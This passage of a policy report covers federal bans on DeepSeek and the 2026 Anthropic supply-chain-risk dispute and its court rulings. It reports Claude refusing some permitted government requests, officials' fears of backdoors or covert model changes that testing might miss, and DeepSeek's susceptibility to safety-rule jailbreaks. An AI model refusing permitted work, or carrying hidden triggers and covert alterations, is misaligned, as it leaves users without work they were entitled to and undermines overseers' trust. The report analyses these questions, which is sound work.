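Mullin's order covers this tool because it extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". But the agency has to find out what is inside the tool, probably by asking the seller. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called tracking these third-party versions a major challenge. It is likely to be harder than finding Kaspersky's code in routers, because Kaspersky could name the partners that licensed its code,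 while DeepSeek has no list of who downloaded its weights. The interim steps the order encourages, such as monitoring an agency's internet traffic, would mostly catch people using DeepSeek's own service.

The wording also leaves some cases unclear. "Developed using" DeepSeek could cover a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers, which contains none of DeepSeek's weights, or even a program that an engineer wrote with DeepSeek's help, which contains no model. A strict reading would be almost impossible to enforce.

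It is debatable whether copies of DeepSeek's model deserve the same treatment as the app. Most of the dangers Homeland Security listed concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal details and runs on servers in China, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to those servers. A copy in Virginia has none of these problems. Unlike Kaspersky's antivirus, it also does not update itself, so testers can examine the version an agency will use.

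The argument for extending the bans to copies of DeepSeek's models is that some of the dangers are in the weights. Homeland Security warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Virginia's order cited studies that had found DeepSeek easy to trick into ignoring its safety rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. A copy would keep that flaw unless someone removed it with further training. Testing cannot rule out a harmful behavior that only a rare input sets off. The case against copies is weaker than the case against the app, but it justifies asking sellers which model they use.

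### Imitation and order

Agencies that banned DeepSeek within days of each other may have copied one another or reacted to the same headlines, and the dates don't show which. The texts are better evidence of copying. The DeepSeek bill reproduced the design of the TikTok act, including its list of officials to consult, and so treated a downloadable model as if it were an app with one provider.

Bans spread quickly when agencies copy one another because each agency has so little to do. NASA did not have to find that DeepSeek was dangerous, notify the company or give it time to reply, all of which the council's procedure requires in some form. That also leaves the company with little to challenge. But no agency has to copy another's ban, and those that do can choose what to cover. Agencies did not have to report these bans to a central office, so the public record does not show how many civilian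 agencies still allowed DeepSeek when Mullin signed his order.

Central orders took longer than the agencies' own bans but did more. Young's instruction gave every agency the same deadline, limited exceptions, and led to a clause that bound contractors. Mullin's order extended the DeepSeek ban to products built on the model, which the earlier device rules had mostly not covered.

A central ban can also end for every agency at once. One legal opinion and a three-sentence memo lifted the TikTok ban for the whole executive branch, but a ban that an agency adopted on its own authority lasts until that agency lifts it.

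## The order to stop using Anthropic and the first month, February to March 2026

President Trump banned Anthropic across federal agencies all at once, in a post on a Friday afternoon, whereas agencies had decided individually to ban DeepSeek. By early March, at least 13 civilian agencies had cut off the company's Claude models or started to. No earlier ban, from Kaspersky to DeepSeek, had spread as quickly. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before used the supply-chain risk label against an American company.

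### Clearances, contracts and two forbidden uses

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials cleared Claude to handle the most sensitive unclassified data. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in its August 2026 ruling.

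Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lethal autonomous warfare could mean that Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike itself.

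In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

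Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, from early December until March 4. Amodei defended the restriction on killing without human supervision because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not foresee, so a promise to act lawfully would not be enough. The Pentagon held that the law and the elected commander in chief set the limits on military power, and that a software supplier should not add its own.

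On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Some senators later called the government's position incoherent, because one threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. The two threats are not quite contradictory, since a department can depend on a tool while distrusting its maker.

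Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. He had offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

### Two posts on February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies like the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

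A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

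Neither post cited a legal authority, as Mortlock and colleagues pointed out three days later. Hegseth's instruction to contractors resembled Part B of Section 889, which also covers contractors' private operations, but Congress had enacted Part B. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* found no comparable precedent for Hegseth's instruction. Read literally, his post barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its other customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the order, though Hegseth never withdrew it.

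### The formal designations

The formal documents came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2. On March 3, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer jointly recommended a designation based on it, and Hegseth signed determinations under Sections 3252 and 4713. Anthropic received the letters, dated March 3, on March 4. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company first saw the written Section 4713 determination on March 19, ten days after it sued.

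The Section 3252 designation kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems. The Section 4713 notice was broader, applying every exclusion the section allows to all of Anthropic's products. Hegseth relied on that section's exception for urgent threats, so Anthropic could respond only afterward. Anthropic argued that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon had accepted the company's limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for another six months. The phase-out alone does not show that there was no emergency, since removing Claude overnight could itself have disrupted military operations.

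On March 5, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That scope was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post, which still stood.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days. He also told them to remove the company from approved product lists and to add the ban to current and future contracts. The California court dates the memorandum March 5, but Anthropic's brief dates it March 6, as does the D.C. Circuit's opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the deadline fell in early September. Anthropic says the Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement,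 although government lawyers later argued the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### The case against Anthropic

Michael's memorandum contains all the reasoning the government had put in writing when it designated Anthropic. He wrote that the company had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat".

He worried most that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. If it felt that the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines", it might disable Claude or change how the model behaved during the fighting, endangering the troops relying on it.

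He also feared that Anthropic could slip in an unapproved modification that the Pentagon would struggle to detect, because engineers cannot inspect an AI model line by line as they can ordinary source code. The model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. In his view, the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

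Both dangers depend on what Anthropic would be willing to do, and much of the memorandum is about lost trust. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He accused the company of using private talks for its own publicity and of becoming hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that the existing terms clearly permitted.

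Michael explained two of these complaints in court declarations later in March. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a redline. The complaint about military operations came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor about one operation.

The D.C. Circuit later strengthened the government's case by noting that Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Because Anthropic can shape the model's refusals during training, it could affect an operation without a remote switch, and the Pentagon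 would learn of an unexpected refusal only when someone needed the answer.

Anthropic's reply begins by describing how the Pentagon runs Claude. Once a model is installed on the department's systems, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. A model in use does not change by itself. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The contract forbade the two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions.

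On trust, Anthropic points out that the government granted its clearance while the same two limits were in force. It also argues that a saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and quietly subverted the software instead of refusing in public. Before the posts, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

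The government has since dropped the memorandum's claim that Anthropic can interfere with a model already in use, and it accepts that Claude is technically no riskier than any other opaque model. It still argues that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before it goes into use to fit "its moral and policy judgments". Testing might miss such a change, the government argues, so the Pentagon has to trust whoever trains the model.

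The government's case therefore depends on how much officials should infer from Anthropic's conduct. A public refusal shows that a company will resist openly, which is fairly weak evidence that it would cheat in secret. But the Kaspersky ruling had already established that the government can stop buying a product without waiting for proof of harm. Two federal courts later weighed much the same record and reached opposite results.

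### Who cut off Claude, and how

Civilian agencies acted without waiting for the Pentagon's paperwork. The California court's ruling draws on their internal messages, which give the best public record of what each agency did. The court treated an agency's action as final if it completed the agency's decision and as interim if the record did not show that the agency had finished deciding.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | What it did | Authority it acted on | Status |
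|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and announced it was dropping the company from its main shared contracts | President's post | Final |
| February 27 | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | President's post | Final |
| February 27 | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Its director announced on X the end of all use | President's post | Final |
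| About February 27 | State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and drop it as a subcontractor | President ("per POTUS") | Final |
| About February 27 | Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude; on March 2 told staff to find out what depended on it | President's post | Interim |
| February 28 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Denied a request to authorize a Claude model, and later announced a general ban | President's post | Final |
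| About February 28 | NASA | Ended at least some access | President's post | Interim |
| March 2 | Treasury | Secretary Scott Bessent announced the end of all use; the models were gone by the end of the week | President ("at the direction of @POTUS") | Final |
| About March 2 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off a website so that nobody could use it | President's post | Interim |
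| About March 2 | Energy Department's nuclear security agency | Paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders | President's post | Final |
| March 3 | Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude "until further guidance" | President's post | Interim |
| Early March | Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff | President's post | Final |
| Early March | Commerce Department | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | President's post | Interim |
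| March 5 or 6 | Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | Sections 3252 and 4713, after Hegseth's post | Final |

The Pentagon was the only agency in the table that acted under a purchasing statute. The others relied on the President's order, and several said so publicly. GSA, for example, announced that it "stands with the President".

The measures differed in scope. GSA's suspension also affected other agencies, because anyone who used Claude through USAi lost access even if their own agency had made no decision. Homeland Security's firewall kept staff from opening Claude but did not in itself end any contract. The stop-work orders interrupted government-funded research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's denial stopped a use that had not yet begun. The State Department interfered most with other companies' business by telling staff to remove Anthropic from contracts on which it was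 only a subcontractor.

The messages record what officials ordered, but in most cases the ruling does not mention whether anyone checked that the orders were carried out. The same gap between orders and verified results appeared in 2018, when agencies reported on their own removal of Kaspersky.

Anthropic also sued four bodies but later conceded there was no evidence that they had carried out the ban: the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. They may have had no Claude to remove. Of the 18 agencies categorized in the ruling, 14 took some step to carry out the ban, but Anthropic chose whom to sue, so the figure does not describe the government as a whole. The government's lawyers argued that the record did not show every agency complying at once.

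### The effect on contractors

The ban spread to private companies just as quickly. Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors might want to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of working with it.

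Some moves away from Claude went beyond what the formal designations required. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, had announced that it would disable Claude, but no Pentagon designation covers the FDA's purchases.

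Trade associations for government contractors described "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" for products that already contained work done with Claude. Under Section 889 or a FASCSA order, a contract clause sets out what a contractor must search for and report, but the President did not explain in his post what counted as using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026.

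### Why the ban spread so fast

The first agencies cut off Claude within hours of the order. By comparison, agencies had 90 days before they had to start removing Kaspersky products, and 30 days to remove TikTok.

The order came from the President, which explains much of this. He addressed every agency in one sentence, and, as with the DeepSeek bans, agency heads did not have to assess the risk or hear from the company first. Some may also have wanted to be seen obeying, since many announced their decisions publicly, but their motives are not on record.

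Claude was also easy to switch off in most offices, unlike the Kaspersky code hidden in routers. Civilian staff mostly reached Claude through shared platforms and websites, where an administrator could cut off everyone's access at once, and other companies' models could do similar work. In court the government described the agencies' actions as routine IT decisions about which optional AI tools to use. The court rejected this defense, but the description fits how little effort the first cut-offs took. The Pentagon, which had put Claude into military systems, gave itself six months to stop using it.

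Officials used none of the procedures that Congress had created for such cases. Venable suggested in the first days that the administration might have FASCSA orders in mind, but no order against Anthropic through the Federal Acquisition Security Council has become public. Even if the council had sent Anthropic a notice on the day of the President's post, the company would have had 30 days to reply, until March 29.

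No contract clause imposed the civilian ban, and Homeland Security issued no Binding Operational Directive. Officials therefore skipped the steps that had slowed every earlier governmentwide ban, but they also lost what those steps provide, including a written finding of risk for civilian systems and a procedure for granting waivers. Thirteen civilian agencies had acted on one social media post, so a court could stop all of them by blocking the order in that post.

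### The injunction of March 26

Anthropic sued on March 9, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and in the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the California court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the dispute as part of an important public debate over who should decide what AI can safely do. The injunction barred the agencies in the suit from carrying out the President's post, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, and restored the situation that existed before the posts.

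The President's ban had been in force for 27 days when the court ruled. The court did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and left every agency free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay. The Section 4713 designation remained in effect because only the D.C. Circuit can review it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on April 8 that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it.

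## Two laws, two courts, and what remains in force, March to December 2026

Two federal courts reached opposite results on different measures against Anthropic. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in northern California held that the President's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other measure, the Section 4713 exclusion. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its purchases, but the civilian agencies that followed the President may not enforce his ban.

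### Why one dispute went to two courts

Hegseth signed two determinations on March 3, and a company has to challenge each in a different court. Congress let only the D.C. Circuit hear challenges to actions under Section 4713. Section 3252 has no such rule, so a company can sue in an ordinary trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic's California suit also covered the two social media posts and the civilian agencies, because neither post was an action under Section 4713.

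The two courts therefore judged different conduct. Lin considered the President's insults, an order that reached into contractors' private business, and what 18 agencies had done. The three judges in Washington considered one department's decision to stop buying from one supplier, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing choice.

They also applied different definitions of supply chain risk:

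| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to maintenance, disposal and retirement |
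| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What is at risk | A national security system | Information technology that the act covers, and the information on it |

In the California case, the government had to show that Anthropic was an "adversary", a word that is much harder to apply to an American company that has a Top Secret clearance and is negotiating a contract. The law in the Washington case uses the word "person", which plainly covers an American company, so the argument there was about the actions the law describes.

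"Sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply bad intent, so a judge could read "otherwise manipulate" as implying it too. A judge could also read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft. "Subvert", the word in Section 3252, is harder to read neutrally.

### The first rulings, March and April

Lin granted the preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that nothing in Section 3252 supports the "Orwellian notion" that officials could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026).

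On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. Judges deciding such a request normally consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and how a suspension would affect the other side and the public. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult," left them for later, and decided the request by comparing the harms.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover from the government, but they considered this a "relatively contained" risk to one company. As evidence, they cited Amodei's assurance to customers in March that the vast majority of them would be unaffected, and his remarks to staff that the public saw Anthropic as the heroes and that its app was second in the App Store. The judges also found no proof that the case had made Anthropic speak less freely.

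The judges weighed this against the military's interest in choosing its own AI supplier during an armed conflict. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and relations had become so bad that Amodei had called some of the department's statements lies. The judges did not want to force the Pentagon to keep dealing with the company.

The order was a limited victory for the government. The judges had not considered whether the exclusion was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges". Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, nevertheless called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. The judges described the exclusion narrowly, writing that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, although Hegseth's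 post had told contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that by June 4 Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on its request to reconsider the exclusion. The company filed a second petition, and the court combined it with the first and asked for another round of briefs.

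### Judge Lin's final judgment

By the summer, both sides in the California case agreed that Lin could decide it on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued a 59-page ruling on August 27, and Anthropic won most of its claims.

Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms would give the company a veto over operations and so met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government replied that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security.

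Lin accepted that the Pentagon deserved deference but found no explanation to defer to, because officials had not said why Anthropic's open refusal suggested it might attack in secret. Many defense suppliers could hide something in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that made a company an adversary, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

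She also thought the Pentagon had an easier option, which was simply to stop buying Claude and accept the help Amodei had offered. The government objected that Anthropic could still come back as another company's subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred firms. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude, so the government's objection had some force.

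Lin found three failures of procedure as well:

- Hegseth wrote that milder measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any.
- He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none discussed milder measures, as the law requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment that the Pentagon's regulation still assigns to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, and he did so while negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this work for AI in a 2025 reorganization.

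The government argued that these errors made no difference because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and that nobody could tell what Congress would have done if it had received a proper notice.

Lin concluded from the timing and the changing explanations that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 17 he told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future updates. Lin also pointed to the government's talks with Anthropic since April about Mythos, the company's restricted model with strong cybersecurity abilities. She did not think officials would seek such a partnership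 with a company they believed to be a saboteur.

#### Free speech and due process

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. It argued that the case was about a contract negotiation, not protected speech, and that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence.

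Lin rejected both arguments, reasoning that limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern even if they come up in a negotiation. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years, and nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth and the President had both attacked the company's attitude and ideology in their orders.

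By the summer, the government's newest argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever its contract allowed. She also reasoned that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed this danger, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not alone explain the ban.

The government has more freedom when it deals with its own employees and contractors than when it regulates the public. In disputes with employees and contractors, courts weigh the speaker's interest against the government's need to run its operations, under a test from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that the test did not apply, because barring a company from every agency and from its private customers goes well beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when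 she asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the President.

On due process, Lin applied the rule from the D.C. Circuit's August decision for Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker. That rule protects a company if the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal benefit, such as eligibility for federal work. Lin found no urgency that excused the Pentagon from giving Anthropic a hearing first, since the Pentagon controls when it installs any new Claude model. She thought a hearing would have mattered because Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it.

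In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) disagreed with the result. He works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. He agreed that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Lin had accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, but she did not think that insisting on contract terms made a supplier an adversary.

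### Which agencies lost, and what the judgment covers

Anthropic had sued 18 departments and agencies. Besides the constitutional claims, it argued that they had broken Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids an agency to impose sanctions or issue orders that the law does not authorize. The results depended on what each agency had done:

| Agencies | Free speech | Due process | Section 558 |
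|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, Office of Personnel Management, Federal Housing Finance Agency, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Anthropic won | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | Anthropic won | Anthropic won | Government won |
| National Endowment for the Arts, Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, Executive Office of the President | Government won | Government won | Government won |

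The five agencies in the middle row won on Section 558 because Anthropic had not shown that their decisions were final. That win probably made little practical difference, since Lin still held that they had violated the Constitution by carrying out the President's order. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of any action by the four bodies in the last row.

Anthropic also won its separate claim that Hegseth and the Pentagon had broken Section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. That claim covered Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with the company. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order and asked Lin to treat it as something Hegseth could not have meant. She refused, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it.

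Anthropic lost one claim against all the defendants, which was that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited a few purchasing statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling therefore prevents agencies from carrying out an order that punishes a company for its speech and gives it no hearing, but it does not otherwise prevent a President from telling agencies to drop a vendor.

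Lin left the exact wording of the relief to a separate order, but she settled its main features:

- **Cancellation.** Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order cancelled. The government wanted them to stay in force while the Pentagon corrected its errors, as the D.C. Circuit had allowed for Hesai. Lin refused because the Pentagon had got the substance wrong as well as the procedure, and five months under her temporary injunction had done no harm that the government could show.
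- **A permanent injunction.** Cancelling the Pentagon's decisions would do nothing about the President's post. The injunction addresses the agencies, because Anthropic had not sued the President himself.
- **Freedom to change suppliers.** Agencies may still end contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.
- **An exception for housing finance.** The Federal Housing Finance Agency also runs the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator. The government argued that courts cannot restrain it in that role, and Anthropic never answered. The injunction therefore does not stop the agency from keeping Claude out of those two companies.

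The government asked for a seven-day pause before the injunction took effect. Lin denied it.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a supply chain risk under Section 4713.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling and describes how the majority read the statute. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic had argued that the definition should require ill intent because Congress wrote it with hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas concluded from the verbs in the definition that the law requires neither a bad motive nor secrecy, and wrote that Anthropic's actions mattered,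 not its reasons for them. To "manipulate" something can mean to operate or control it with skill, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow.

The argument is that Anthropic controls the product's design because it shapes how Claude behaves, and that this design may lead Claude to decline a task and so deny the user a function. If the user is a military unit, the Pentagon then faces a risk that the statute covers, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the design.

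The D.C. Circuit drew the facts for this largely from Anthropic's own statements. The company trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Amodei had written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic had also blocked Claude entirely from certain tasks, including helping to make biological and nuclear weapons. The judges also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon about whether the contract allowed a use in an overseas operation. They concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would do what it needed.

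Lin had discussed the same incidents and given them little weight, because she was considering whether Anthropic would secretly sabotage a military system, and they hardly suggest that it would. The majority in Washington gave even innocent refusals weight because it was considering whether Claude might fail to do what a commander wanted.

According to the majority, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, so it should learn about most refusals in advance. But tests cannot cover every situation in a war, and a refusal could matter most in one that nobody thought to test.

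The majority rejected the constitutional claims. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, given its reasons and then let the company contest them. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed by four technology trade groups, had argued that the Pentagon skipped steps that Section 4713 requires and in effect debarred a company without a debarment procedure. The majority accepted the urgent exclusion as lawful.

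#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented on the definition of supply chain risk. She used the same rules for reading statutes as the majority, along with the act's history, and concluded that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who deliberately and deceptively subvert products. An American company that publicly refuses a contract term does not fit that description.

She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would become "not only a risk but a certainty" as soon as the Pentagon found those limits unreasonable. Many suppliers of licensed software could be in that position. For example, a company that sells mapping software for 500 users and locks out the 501st is controlling the product and denying a function, openly and under a contract.

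CCIA warned that the Pentagon could now use the act to pressure companies in contract talks. Section 4713 requires written findings, which could restrain a Secretary who wanted to exclude the mapping company. In Anthropic's case, though, Hegseth found under Section 3252 that milder measures were not available, and there was no sign that he had considered any.

### How far the two rulings conflict

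The two courts' readings of the statutes do not contradict each other, because Congress used different words in the 2010 and 2018 laws. Lin held under the 2010 law that Anthropic is not "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and Katsas held under the 2018 law that it is a "person" who might "manipulate" one.

The two rulings do conflict on the Constitution. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, after the same negotiation and public quarrel. Lin concluded that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin also thought Anthropic should have had a hearing first, but the D.C. Circuit thought a prompt hearing afterward was enough.

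Part of the disagreement arises because the courts reviewed different measures. A refused contract term is a believable reason for the department to exclude a supplier from its own purchases, but a much less believable one for barring that supplier from the Treasury, the housing regulator and every defense contractor's private business. A court could therefore consistently find the narrow measure lawful and the wider ones retaliatory. But Lin also held that the Section 3252 designation was retaliatory, even though its legal effect was narrower than that of the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

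Neither court has to follow the other. A D.C. Circuit ruling does not bind a federal judge in California, whose decisions go on appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

### What is in force

The Pentagon lost little from Lin's ruling in its own purchasing. The Section 4713 exclusion covers all of Anthropic's products, including those for national security systems, so it does everything the Section 3252 designation did. What the government lost was the spread of the ban to other agencies and to contractors' private business. The position after the two rulings is as follows:

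| Who | What binds them | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Its own Section 4713 exclusion, which keeps Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts | Lift the exclusion, or keep it |
| Defense contractors | They may not use Claude on work for the Pentagon | Use Claude on work for anyone else |
| The 13 civilian agencies that acted on the President's post | Lin's judgment forbids them to carry out the post | Buy Claude, or drop it for ordinary reasons such as price |
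| The four bodies that Anthropic sued without evidence of any action | Neither the exclusion nor Lin's judgment | Decide for themselves |
| Agencies that Anthropic did not sue | The judgment does not name them. The President addressed his post to them too, but Lin has held that carrying it out was unconstitutional | Probably decide for themselves, with less legal certainty |
| Civilian contractors, state governments and private customers | No federal ban | Use Claude, subject to their own contracts |

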